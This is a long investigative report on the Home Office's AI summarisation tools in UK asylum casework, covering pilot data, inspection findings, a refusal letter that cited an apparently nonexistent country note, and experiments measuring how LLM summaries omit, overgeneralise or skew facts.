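Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. The Home Office has no plans for an audit because, it says, the tools are still at an early stage. That is an odd reason not to audit a tool already available to every asylum caseworker, though auditors might struggle to assess one whose prompt or model changes every few weeks. The department could address this by recording which version produced each summary.

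The Home Office has promised updated evaluations, but its statement to WIRED, as reported, gives no date for them. In April Norris had said only that the department's analysts planned further evaluations "in due course". The tool may have changed again by the time one appears. OpenAI told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January 2027. If ACS runs on GPT-4 and not GPT-4o, the Home Office will probably have to move to a newer model, and the results for the 203 summaries will be for a version no longer in use.

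Outside scrutiny may come from the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI). Alsherif and Deen called for an inspection in June. In October Alsherif told WIRED that the inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information while drawing up topics for the following year. The inspectorate would not confirm which topics it was considering. It said it knew of the concerns about AI, and pointed to its earlier finding that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools "were varied". That tool was probably APS. The inspectorate last reviewed asylum casework between June and December 2025, according to Tuckett, and at that time APS was in national use and ACS was not.

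Pressure for more disclosure continued after the October findings. Later that month the group published a wider study of AI in immigration control. In Open Rights Group's press release for the study, *New report*, Ribeiro-Addy says the Home Office has been reluctant to publish documents that would explain the problems with AI in asylum processing and how it is addressing them. Elton (2026) described the study's findings in the Big Issue in mid-November, in *AI is creating a 'digital hostile environment', report warns*. If the inspectorate includes ACS in its annual priorities, which it has yet to publish, inspectors could ask for the marking forms, including the relevance scores, and compare the failed summaries with the decisions that followed.

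## Policy summaries and general chatbots in asylum decisions and appeals

ACS summarises what an applicant said in the interview, while Asylum Policy Search (APS) summarises official information about the country the applicant fled. The Home Office gave APS to all decision-makers nine months before ACS. Some caseworkers have also used general chatbots, which the department does not permit for this work. Lawyers and judges also use general chatbots in appeals.

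### How APS answers a question

When a caseworker types a question into a chat window, APS finds relevant CPINs and writes a summary with references. APS also covers responses to Country of Origin Information Requests. The Home Office produces these to answer caseworkers' specific queries, according to ICIBI's *Inspection report on Home Office country of origin information* (2026). The caseworker has to open the full document before relying on the summary.

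The Home Office has not explained how the search works. Tools of this kind usually split documents into passages, pick the passages closest in meaning to the question, and send only those to the model. If APS does the same, it can miss the right passage or misstate one it finds. As with interview summaries, references make a misstatement easier to catch than an omission.

A CPIN is itself a summary. The Home Office's *Purpose, methodology and use (accessible)* (2026) describes how its Country Policy and Information Team writes one. Researchers gather public material, from UN reports to podcasts, select what is relevant and footnote every source. The team then adds an assessment of questions such as whether a particular group is at risk, whether the state can protect people in that group, and whether they could live safely elsewhere in the country. Caseworkers must apply the assessment, but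 they can reach a different conclusion if the facts of the case justify it.

Alsherif describes the output of APS as "summaries of summaries". Each round of summarising can omit a caveat that matters to a particular applicant. An assessment describes what happens "in general", which the Home Office defines as mostly, usually or typically. A CPIN can list many serious abuses and still conclude that there is no general risk, because most members of the group are very unlikely to suffer them.

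Suppose the CPIN for the shopkeeper's country concludes that people threatened by the militia can generally move to another city, but adds three pages later that the militia has pursued men who refused to pay. His caseworker asks APS whether he could relocate and gets the general conclusion without the exception. If the ACS summary also omits the militiaman's visit to the uncle's house, the two summaries are consistent and together support refusal. If either summary had included the missing fact, the caseworker might have looked for the other.

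People also lose information when they condense country evidence. EIN's *Home Office country information on Afghanistan and Colombia examined* describes a review of the Afghan CPINs by Kauthar Menhal, an independent researcher. Menhal praised the research but found that, in several cases, the evidence indicated a well-founded fear of persecution that the policy conclusions did not fully reflect. The Home Office called this criticism over-generalised. If Menhal is right, APS could summarise an assessment accurately and still mislead the caseworker. The consequences could be large. The share of Afghan applicants who received a positive initial decision fell from 98% to 44% in a year, and the drop appeared to coincide with the publication of updated CPINs.

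Alsherif also objects that APS relies almost entirely on Home Office documents, which are slow to change. The department normally updates a CPIN about every two years and does not write one for every country or topic. A caseworker who reads CPINs without APS faces the same limits, but APS makes them worse if its answer omits the research cut-off date, or if the caseworker is less inclined to look further because the answer is fluent.

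### The APS pilot

The Home Office tested APS between October and December 2024 in two decision-making units that had not taken part in the ACS pilot.

| | With APS | Without APS |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | 50 | 30 |
| Logged cases | 270 | 214 |
| Logged cases per person | 5.4 | 7.1 |

Caseworkers with the tool spent 37 minutes less per case on country research than those without it, saving about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The Home Office did not publish the average research time for either group, so the percentage saved is unknown. It reported that the two groups had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, which makes this comparison somewhat better than the one in the ACS pilot. Caseworkers reported their own times in both pilots.

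The group without APS logged about a third more cases per person. Some people may have worked fewer hours or forgotten to log cases, so this doesn't show that the tool slowed people down. At 5.4 cases each, a saving of 37 minutes per case comes to about 3.3 hours per person over the whole pilot, too little to have much effect on the number of cases they finished.

Users reported that APS gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries. The Home Office did not publish the number of queries or explain what went wrong with the other 18%. Some may have concerned subjects that no CPIN covers, in which case a good tool should have shown that no answer was available.

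Thirty-nine of the 50 users answered the survey. Of these, 31 (79%) were confident that APS represented the CPIN accurately, two (5%) were not, and six presumably gave a neutral answer or none. Among all 50 users, the share who were confident could be anywhere from 62% to 84%, depending on the views of the 11 who did not reply. Only 21 of the 39 said they would continue using the tool, and some saw no advantage over searching the CPINs themselves. Three-quarters of respondents wanted improvements, such as more sources. The Home Office replied that it had limited the tool deliberately, to protect caseworkers' autonomy and avoid over-reliance.

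None of these figures is an error rate. Specialists compared every summary in the ACS pilot with the transcript, but the Home Office reported no similar check of APS's answers. A user can be confident in an answer that omits an exception, especially if they haven't read the CPIN closely enough to know the exception exists. Reviewers did examine a sample of decisions and sustained a similar proportion in both groups. As in the ACS pilot, that check could have missed a moderate decline in quality.

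The Home Office refused a request for more information about how it had evaluated the pilots. The ICO, which regulates freedom of information, upheld the refusal in June 2026 in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). It accepted that the department could rely on exemptions for policy still being formulated and for information that others had provided in confidence. By then, caseworkers across the country had been using APS for about eleven months.

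### National use and the end of testing

APS was available in every decision-making unit by July 2025. Tuckett, whose inspectors surveyed decision-makers that summer, found that its effectiveness and reliability "were varied". Of the 252 who answered the question about AI, 95 (38%) had used APS and 142 (56%) had used no AI tool. Managers blamed low awareness of APS on the Home Office's rollout of Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose AI assistant, at about the same time as the APS launch. Staff could not use Copilot for asylum decisions.

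In the same survey, excluding those who chose "not applicable", 72 of 138 respondents (52%) agreed that the AI tools they had used provided accurate and relevant information, and 21 (15%) disagreed. Fewer, 55 of 137 (40%), agreed that the tools had helped their productivity, and 38 (28%) disagreed. These results are less favourable than the pilot's, but they are not a reliable measure of APS, because the questions covered every AI tool and at least 28 of the 138 had said earlier in the survey that they had not used any.

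In April 2026 Norris told MPs that specialists were still testing APS with the Country Policy and Information Team, and that users could report errors to a dedicated inbox. In August his successor, Turley, confirmed that the testing had ended, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. Open Rights Group found that nobody checks the quality of the text APS generates.

The specialists may have finished a planned round of tests, but their results would gradually go out of date. The Home Office publishes new CPINs and archives old ones, so a question that APS answered correctly in April could get a wrong answer in October if the search returns a passage from a superseded note. A change of model could also affect the answers. Norris said the department logs all questions put to the tool and can audit them. Specialists could therefore rerun a random sample each month and compare the answers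 with the current CPINs.

### Copilot and ChatGPT in casework

Tuckett's inspectors found evidence that caseworkers had used AI applications such as Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. Managers told the inspectors they had dealt with these instances. Tuckett did not report how many there were, what the caseworkers had asked the chatbots to do, or whether anyone had reopened the decisions.

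In the survey, 38 of the 252 decision-makers who responded (15%) said they had used an AI tool other than ACS or APS as part of the interview or decision process. Some of these uses may have been harmless, such as correcting the grammar of a letter, and people who had broken the rules may have been reluctant to admit it. The respondents were also volunteers, so 15% is not a reliable estimate for all caseworkers.

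APS searches a limited set of official documents, and the Home Office keeps a record of the questions. A general chatbot without access to those documents can answer from patterns learned in training, and may produce a convincing title and date for a document that does not exist. If a caseworker uses a personal account, the department may have no record of the exchange.

In March 2026 Norris said that the department was also working on a letter writing assistant for asylum caseworkers. He did not say which documents it would use. If it drafts from ACS and APS summaries, it could copy a mistake from either into a decision letter.

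### AI-found sources in the country notes

AI has also been used in the documents that APS searches. Robert Karl, an academic at Minerva University in the United States, reviewed the Home Office's information on Colombia for the chief inspector's advisory group, which considered it in December 2025. EIN reports that Karl found web links in two footnotes that had come through ChatGPT. One of them was in a group of three sources that ChatGPT seemed to have made up. Karl thought the authors had used AI sparingly and rated the quality of the sources as generally good.

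The Home Office agreed that it needed to declare where it had used AI, but not to explain in detail how. In June 2026 its note on methodology said that CPINs "may have been developed" using AI and that a human editor always reviews the result. This statement covers every CPIN, so a caseworker or judge can't tell from it whether AI was used for the one they are reading. Human review also doesn't guarantee that problems will be caught. The department's standard process includes internal and external review and approval by a senior official, and if the Colombia note went through it, the reviewers missed what Karl found.

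The main safeguard for APS would also fail to detect a false source in a CPIN. Suppose a CPIN cites an invented report as evidence that police in a certain city protect witnesses, and APS repeats the claim accurately. A caseworker who follows the rules and opens the CPIN will find the same claim there, with a footnote. The caseworker would have to look for the original report to discover the problem. Karl could do this because the Home Office footnotes its sources, but a caseworker with a decision to write has much less time.

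### The Moroccan case and the missing country note

In July 2026 the Guardian reported the case of a Moroccan woman who had come to the UK with her child. She said her family had forced her into marriage as a minor and that her husband had raped and abused her for years. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* adds that she described him as a powerful convicted criminal and feared he would kill her if she returned. The Home Office refused her claim in a letter that cited a CPIN dated July 2021 as evidence that Morocco offered sufficient protection to women in her position.

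She appealed, and the judge could find no such document in the public domain. The Country Policy and Information Team, which writes the CPINs, could not confirm that it had existed. The judge concluded that it apparently never existed and said the refusal showed signs of AI use, according to an account of the Guardian's report in the Russian news agency RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026). The Guardian asked the government for the document and did not receive it. The woman's case was ongoing at the time.

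The evidence that the document was missing is strong, because the team that writes CPINs should be able to identify one from the country and date. A search of the government's website alone would prove little, since the Home Office moves CPINs to its intranet and to a European country information site when it replaces or withdraws them.

The evidence that AI invented the document is weaker. RIA Novosti reported this as fact, but the judge said only that the refusal showed signs of AI use. A caseworker could have copied the reference from an older letter, or garbled the title and date of a different document. A chatbot is a plausible explanation, since LLMs are known to invent official-looking references and inspectors had already found chatbots in use for decision letters. Confirming it would take an admission from the caseworker or a record of the chatbot exchange.

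None of the published accounts links the document to ACS or APS. ACS does not supply country information. APS is a less likely source than a general chatbot because it answers from existing CPINs, although a model can misstate a reference even when it has the right documents. The published accounts do not date the refusal, and before July 2025 only the pilot units are known to have had APS. The Home Office could settle part of the question by searching the APS log for queries about Morocco.

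Whichever explanation is right, if the note never existed, nobody could have opened it before the woman's refusal letter went out. A caseworker who followed the rule to read the full CPIN would have found the mistake in a few minutes. Instead, it came to light on her appeal.

### AI summaries on appeal

Lawyers also submit invented references to the tribunal. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the Upper Tribunal dealt with two cases in which the judges criticised legal representatives over their use of AI. Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools* reports around fifty cases with fake citations in England and Wales.

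The Upper Tribunal has since changed its claim form for judicial review, a challenge to the lawfulness of an official decision. A legal representative must now sign a statement that every legal authority cited exists, that a reader can find it from the citation, and that it supports the point made. A lawyer who signs this and cites a false authority should expect a referral to their regulator. The statement does not cover the country evidence in a Home Office refusal letter, although the July 2021 CPIN would not have met the requirement that cited sources exist.

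The tribunal also considered that a lawyer who uploads confidential papers to an open AI tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, which breaches the client's confidentiality and waives legal privilege (the client's right to keep legal advice private). It considered that lawyers could use closed tools such as Copilot for tasks like summarising without those risks. Mondaq expects further argument on this point because it is unclear what submissions the judges heard about it. The ruling was about lawyers, but a caseworker who pasted an interview record into ChatGPT would raise a similar concern about the applicant's confidentiality.

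Judges may also use Copilot Chat, which is available through their official accounts. The judiciary's guidance on AI, reissued in October 2025, describes summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task, but advises against using AI for legal research or legal analysis. A judge could therefore use Copilot to get an overview of an appeal bundle (the documents for the hearing), but not to decide whether the applicant's account is credible. Judges must take care that summaries are accurate, and they remain personally responsible for whatever they issue in their own name.

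An asylum claim may therefore pass through several summaries, some of them written by people:

| Original material | What it becomes | Who or what condenses it |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's spoken answers | Interview record, sometimes in note form | Caseworker |
| Interview record | Case summary | ACS |
| Reports about the country | CPIN | Country Policy and Information Team, sometimes with AI |
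| CPIN | Answer to a caseworker's question | APS |
| All the evidence in the case | Decision letter | Caseworker |
| Appeal bundle | Overview for the judge | Copilot, if the judge uses it |

An appeal can correct an earlier omission. If the Home Office refused the shopkeeper's claim, the appeal bundle should contain the full interview record, including the militiaman's visit to his uncle's house. A Copilot summary of the bundle's several hundred pages might leave the visit out again, particularly if the refusal letter never mentioned it. If the shopkeeper had been able to find a lawyer, the lawyer could direct the judge to the right page.

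## Experiments on what AI summaries leave out or change

The Home Office's checks showed how often ACS summaries failed, but gave little explanation of why. Controlled experiments can help to explain the failures, because researchers change one factor, such as who writes the summary or the gender of the person it describes, and keep most others fixed. The experiments below used inquiry submissions, scientific papers and care records, not asylum interviews, and most of the models tested were several generations old by late 2026.

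### Five submissions to an Australian inquiry

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, hired Amazon Web Services to test how well an LLM could summarise public submissions. The trial ran from 15 January to 16 February 2024, according to ASIC's description, quoted by interest.co.nz. The submissions came from a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, so they resembled the longer responses that British departments receive from organisations. The team compared several models and chose Llama2-70B, an open model from Meta. According to an account reproduced in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the model summarised five submissions and was prompted to pick out mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page numbers and context.

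ASIC staff did the same task as the model, with identical instructions, according to Riotact (2024). Reviewers then marked the summaries without knowing that a model had written some of them. They found wrong information, missing nuance, misplaced context and overlooked emphasis in some summaries, which the model had written. *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* (Wright, 2024) reports that the model scored lower than the staff on every criterion. The trial's report also warned that AI summaries could create work, because staff would have to check the facts or because the original presented the information better. Some caseworkers in the ACS pilot also complained about the extra checking.

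The trial tested fabrication, distortion and omission together, so it is better evidence of overall quality than of how often each error occurs. The sample of five submissions is also very small. FST Media's *ASIC's GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* gives a figure of around 50, from an ASIC official who told a Senate committee about the experiment. The team may have loaded 50 submissions and marked five.

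Amazon said the result showed the value of a human reader who can "read between the lines", according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*. Reviewers of the Department for Transport's tool complained instead that it read too much between the lines. In both cases the tool misjudges what a writer meant, leaving points out if it infers too little and adding them if it infers too much.

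The scores are now out of date. Amazon noted that promising new models had come out during the trial and that other models might perform differently, and ASIC expected later models to do better. Even for Llama 2, the result may not hold for other tasks. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) cites an earlier clinical study in which researchers preferred summaries from adapted versions of Llama 2 and GPT models to human ones for completeness and correctness.

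The design is less dated. Blind marking of human and machine summaries of the same documents would provide the human benchmark that the ACS pilot lacked. The Home Office could repeat the experiment with a current model and a few hundred closed cases.

### Claims that grow in the summary

Peters and Chin-Yee studied one form of distortion, in which the summary makes a broader claim than the source. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models and looked for three changes:

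- a statement about a limited group became a statement about a whole category
- a result in the past tense moved into the present
- a finding became a recommendation

One abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers" the risk, which presents a correlation as a cause. Another study found that two weekly doses of a drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with diabetes. Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". Leaving out the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo distorted the finding by making it too general.

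The newer models summarised 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of these already contained a broad claim, so a model could overgeneralise only the other 80. The percentages below are shares of those 80, so they are higher than the published percentages, which are shares of all 100.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 73 (91%) |
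| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 61 (76%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 67 (84%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 8 (10%) |

Sources disagree about whether ACS uses GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but both families had this tendency. With a plain request, 50 of the 100 summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, contained a broad claim, as did 65 of those from the newer ChatGPT-4o. Other newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, though the Claude models stayed fairly close to the original texts throughout. A department therefore can't assume that an upgrade will fix this fault, or that results for one company's model apply to another's.

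Experts' summaries were less likely than models' summaries of the same material to contain broad claims. Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with experts' summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they made broad claims. They describe the models' summaries as nearly five times as likely as the experts' to contain such a claim, but the figure of 4.85 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the event is common. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad claim, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many. The experts were also writing for other specialists, so a caseworker making notes in a hurry might not do as well.

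Under the paper's definition, a general statement about a category is always in the present tense, so moving a result into the present is almost enough by itself to count as overgeneralising. In all eight sets of detailed results for the older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved from past to present. Some of these changes would mislead hardly anyone. For example, one abstract said that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The percentages in the table therefore probably overstate how often a reader would be misled. But the models also dropped limits that matter. GPT-4 Turbo replaced a limited statement with a general one in 51 of 200 summaries.

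Of the government tools, Asylum Policy Search has the task most like summarising scientific papers, because country notes also contain findings with limits attached. The results apply less directly to ACS, since applicants mostly describe particular events, but applicants also qualify what they say. Suppose the shopkeeper says the fire was "in August, I think, or maybe the end of July", and the summary gives only August. If he said July at his screening interview, he appears to have contradicted himself, although his actual answer allowed for either month.

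### Asking for accuracy

The second column of results in the table came from a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. Across the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, that instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. With it, DeepSeek overgeneralised 67 abstracts instead of 29. Only the Claude model improved. A prompt to work step by step made no significant difference overall, although it also made some models worse.

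Nobody knows why the instruction backfired. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest it may be like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which makes them think of one, but they did not test this and are wary of treating models like people. The instruction also did not mention tense or scope, so a model could follow it by avoiding false facts and still broaden the conclusion.

More specific instructions may work better. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes a 2026 study of six models and 100 scientific articles that measured how often summaries presented correlations as causes. The study found that adding guardrails to the prompt could reduce the problem. The two results are compatible if models respond well to a rule about a particular error and badly to a general request for care. Either way, the effect of a prompt has to be measured, so an instruction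 to be accurate in the Home Office's secret prompt would not be evidence that the summaries are accurate.

### The same care record for a man and a woman

A summary can also treat groups of people differently even when every sentence is accurate. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for this with real records of older people receiving care from a London local authority. Social workers had written a short description of each person's needs, and Rickman made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender.

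This method tests counterfactual fairness, which means that the output for a person should be the same as if one trait, here gender, had been different. Rickman used Llama 3 to correct the spelling and punctuation and then to change the gender. A separate program compared the versions sentence by sentence, and Rickman discarded any pair whose sentence or word counts did not match, which left 617 pairs.

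Four models summarised both versions at six different length settings, producing 29,616 summaries (617 × 2 × 4 × 6). Two of the models, BART and T5, were from 2019. The others, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, were small open models from 2024. Rickman measured how positive or negative each summary sounded, and counted words about physical health, mental health and appearance, along with subjective words such as "rude". Rickman dropped a third measure of tone because it scored the original descriptions differently by gender, even though they were otherwise identical.

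Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. Gemma showed the largest differences of the four models. Its summaries of men were more negative and emphasised physical and mental health more, while its summaries of women more often played down their needs. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a 2026 commentary, gives an example in which the man's summary kept the direct language about cognitive decline and fracture risk, while the woman's described the same facts as emotional sensitivity and anxiety.

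Councils allocate care according to need, so a summary that describes someone's needs in milder language could deprive them of a service. Rickman did not test whether social workers would decide differently after reading such a summary.

A reader could detect this bias only by comparing the woman's summary with the man's, because hers would look reasonable beside her own record. The Home Office's specialists mark ACS summaries one at a time against the transcript, so they could miss a similar pattern even if they marked every summary correctly.

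The results do not show whether ACS has such a pattern. Rickman did not test GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and two models of similar size and age gave opposite results, so neither result reliably predicts how another model would perform. The records were also short, at 200 to 500 words. An asylum transcript can run to 50 pages, so the model has to leave out far more.

Rickman also removed any record that mentioned domestic violence, because changing the gender would have changed the situation. That was sensible for the experiment, but it excluded the kind of evidence that some women's asylum claims depend on, including that of the Moroccan woman whose refusal letter cited a missing country note. The method would still work for claims where gender makes little difference to the risk. For example, a militia could demand money from a woman who owned a shop and burn it down when she refused, and the summary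 of her interview should contain the same facts as the male shopkeeper's.

### A hundred runs of a rebuilt prompt

An LLM can write two different summaries of the same document because it chooses each word from several likely candidates. Developers control how random the choice is with a setting called temperature. At 0 the model almost always chooses the most likely word, and it chooses other words more often as the temperature rises. In tests by Peters and Chin-Yee, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad claim by 76%. Users can't change the setting on the ordinary ChatGPT website, but a department that builds its own tool normally can.

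In October 2026 Illingworth tried to study this variation in ACS from the outside by rebuilding the prompt that the Home Office had refused to publish, sitting the interview in person, and running the prompt a hundred times to see how the output changed.

Repeated runs can show whether a model omits a fact consistently or only some of the time. Suppose the model summarises the shopkeeper's transcript a hundred times, and 80 of the summaries mention the militiaman's visit to the uncle's house. The true rate at which it mentions the visit when summarising that transcript is then probably between 71% and 87%. The caseworker receives only one summary, so whether it mentions the visit is partly luck. A second summary would help, because the chance that both omit the visit is only about 4% (0.2 × 0.2), and the caseworker could check any fact on which the two differed.

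If none of the hundred summaries includes the visit, running the tool again won't help. The model or the prompt is consistently dropping that kind of fact, and someone has to change one of them. The summaries would also agree with each other, which might give the caseworker false confidence.

Stable averages can hide this variation. Peters and Chin-Yee gave several models the same abstracts more than once and found no significant change in the overall rate of broad claims. But if a model overgeneralises 40 abstracts in each round, they may not be the same 40. For the 100 full articles, even the averages varied between rounds. ChatGPT-4's odds ratios compared with the human summaries were 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5 in three rounds, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap.

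A reconstruction like Illingworth's cannot measure the error rate of ACS. The real prompt may specify different facts, or a different length or order, so the rebuilt prompt could have caused any omission in the hundred runs. An outsider would also have to guess the model version and temperature, and Alsherif points out that nothing guarantees the prompt stays the same between cases.

Relying on a single interview is a further limitation. A hundred summaries of one interview do not show how often the tool fails on long transcripts, on interviews conducted through an interpreter, or on accounts that applicants tell out of order.

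The Home Office could test at little cost whether the failures were due to chance. It could run each of the 45 transcripts whose summaries failed the first review through the tool another 20 times and have specialists check the results. If a transcript's summaries failed nearly every time, that would suggest a problem with the prompt or the model. If most of the new summaries passed, chance would explain much of the 22% failure rate, and comparing two or three summaries of each interview might catch many of the faults.

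### Newer models and asylum testimony

Fabrication seems to have become less common since the models in these experiments came out, but it has not disappeared. In April 2026 Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper Illingworth had co-written about poetry workshops and environmental change. The summary said the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study had not looked at memory. By November, Illingworth found that invented references had almost stopped and that the most common fault was now overstating the source.

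Illingworth informally tested four chatbots on health questions in October 2026. The result was similar, with the errors gone but the omissions still there. One person's tests are weak evidence about models in general, but if the pattern holds, an upgrade would mostly remove the errors that a caseworker has some chance of noticing and leave the omissions, which are harder to see.

Asylum testimony may also pose particular problems for summaries. An essay published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, argues that a polished summary can obscure the details that prove a claim, because people describe trauma in fragments, often through an interpreter, and a tidy story easily persuades readers. This argument is plausible, but it is not an experimental result.

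The effect could help or harm an applicant. Suppose the shopkeeper first says that two men came to his uncle's house, then corrects this to one a page later. A summary that mentions only one man leaves out the correction, which a suspicious caseworker might have held against him. A summary that reports both numbers without saying he corrected himself makes him look inconsistent. If he broke down while describing the fire and the interviewer noted it, a summary might omit this detail, which the caseworker might have weighed in his favour.

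Researchers could test this with mock transcripts instead of real applicants' data. They could write each transcript to contain a known set of important facts, then write a second version that gives the same facts out of order, with corrections and interpreter's queries. If the model's summaries kept 95% of the facts from the orderly versions and 80% from the disordered ones, the difference would measure how much more the summaries leave out when an applicant's account is disordered.

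## Whether officials check the output against the source

Departments usually defend these tools by saying that a person stays in charge. How much protection that gives depends on what the person does with the source. Even if a department requires officials to read it, they may not do so, or may read it without comparing the tool's output with it. The department will find out only if someone audits for this. In asylum casework the rule is clear, but there is little public evidence about whether officials follow it, whether they compare the output with the source, or whether anyone audits this. There is better evidence for consultations, because Consult shows officials each answer beside its labels and records when they open it.

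### The duty to read all the evidence

In April 2026 Norris told MPs that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes about a claimant before deciding the claim. Alsherif and Deen object that no rule requires caseworkers to check the AI's output against the original material, so the quality of the checking depends on the individual caseworker.

Both statements can be true. A caseworker might read the shopkeeper's whole transcript on Monday, including the militiaman's visit to the uncle's house, and write the decision on Thursday with only the summary open. That caseworker has obeyed the rule without comparing the two documents, and they will include the visit in the decision letter only if they remember it or made a note. A duty to verify the summary therefore matters much more for caseworkers who write from it than for those who write from the transcript. The Home Office has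 not published how many write from the summary.

Checking the output would also be slow. Johari (2026) points out that ACS presents its reconstruction of the applicant's account without marking where it departs from the source. A caseworker therefore has to check every sentence, not just the doubtful ones.

Norris also told MPs that the department's quality reviewers check whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim. This check works well for a medical report, which the decision letter either deals with or ignores, but less well for an interview, which almost every refusal letter will mention. A reviewer would have to read the transcript as well as the letter to notice that the letter left out the visit. Even then, the reviewer could not tell whether the caseworker had skipped that page or had read it and thought it unimportant.

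APS has a similar gap. Caseworkers must open the full country note before relying on an answer, and Norris said the department logs every question put to the tool. A log of questions does not show whether a caseworker opened the note or how much of it they read.

Public evidence of how caseworkers use ACS comes mainly from the pilot. Some said they saved little time because the summary had no source references, which suggests that at least a few were going back to the transcript. Tony Vaughan KC, a Labour MP who chairs the cross-party parliamentary group on refugees, told Computing that AI "can never be a substitute for reading all the documents". Ministers agree in principle. The dispute is over whether caseworkers who have a summary still have a reason to read everything.

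### Where the saved time comes from

Illingworth argues that the government's two main claims about ACS conflict. Ministers say that caseworkers still read every document and that the tool saves 23 minutes per case. The pilot measured the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts. If they had read the summary and still read every page as carefully as before, that time should have gone up slightly. On this argument, the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

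The best reply is that many caseworkers already know the case. Users in the pilot told the Home Office that the summary acted as a refresher. A caseworker who conducted the interview has already heard every answer. A summary could save them time even if they still read the whole record, because they might reread less of it to work out how the account fits together.

The better explanation depends partly on how long the transcripts were. The pilot's figures imply average review times of about 72 minutes without ACS and 49 minutes with it. The table assumes 300 words a page and a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

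| Length of transcript | Time for one full reading | Readings possible in 72 minutes | Readings possible in 49 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pages | 38 minutes | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 40 pages | 50 minutes | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 50 pages | 63 minutes | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If the average transcript had 30 pages, ACS users had time to read all of it and reread about a third. If it had 50 pages, they could not have read it all at that speed, even if they spent no time on the summary. The Home Office says transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, which suggests the average is lower, but it has not published the figure. Note-taking would leave less time for reading, but people who know a text can read it faster.

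The reply also depends on the same person interviewing and deciding. In a July 2025 survey, Tuckett's inspectors asked decision-makers how often they applied an "interview-decide" model in their unit, which presumably means that the interviewer also decides the claim. Of 252 respondents, 184 (73%) answered "always" or "often", which makes the reply stronger than critics tend to allow. But the survey took place before the national rollout of ACS, and the other 27% said they used the model only sometimes, rarely or never.

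Staff turnover weakens the reply. The inspectors calculated that decision-makers were leaving at an annual rate of 42.2% between April 2024 and May 2025. At that rate, about a fifth of interviewers would have left within six months of an interview, compared with about a tenth at the 22% rate the Home Office reported for 2025. A new official must then decide the claim, and the summary is their introduction to it. They have not read the transcript before, so if they read all of it, the summary does not save them a rereading.

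The Home Office could test the two explanations with information it already has or could easily collect. It could compare the time saved in the pilot by caseworkers who had conducted the interview with the time saved by those who had not. If the summary mainly refreshes caseworkers' memories, most of the saving should come from the first group. A similar saving among people new to the case would suggest they were reading less of the transcript. Software that recorded which pages a caseworker opened, and for how long, would give more direct evidence.

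Examining the decision letters would be better still. Specialists could list the important facts that each ACS summary left out, then count how often the letters mentioned them. They could run ACS afterwards on the comparison group's transcripts to see which facts it would have omitted. If both groups of caseworkers mentioned those facts equally often, the omissions probably did little harm, however long the caseworkers spent reading. If ACS users mentioned them less often, the summaries were influencing decisions, even though the caseworkers interviewed after the pilot did not think so.

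### Pressure on caseworkers

Many decision-makers felt they had too little time when ACS was introduced. In the inspectors' survey, 211 of 252 decision-makers (84%) said that senior managers and leaders in asylum prioritised the quantity of their work. Five said quality, and 27 said both. 26% said they regularly met their targets, and 70% wanted to leave within a year. Unhappy staff may have been more likely to answer the survey, and senior managers told inspectors that quantity and quality mattered equally. But managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, when no core decision-making unit was meeting its quality target. In response to the inspection, the Home Office noted that turnover was still lower than in 2021.

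The quality target is that at least 75% of decisions should receive one of the top two scores on the department's five-point scale. The inspectors analysed 3,040 routinely sampled decisions from November 2024 to October 2025:

| Score | What reviewers found | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| QS1 | Under 20% minor errors | 1,174 | 39% |
| QS2 | 20% or more minor errors | 456 | 15% |
| QS3 | At least one significant error | 687 | 23% |
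| QS4 | At least one fail error, but the outcome was probably correct | 537 | 18% |
| QS5 | A fail error, and the outcome was probably wrong or the error concerned a special policy such as safeguarding | 186 | 6% |

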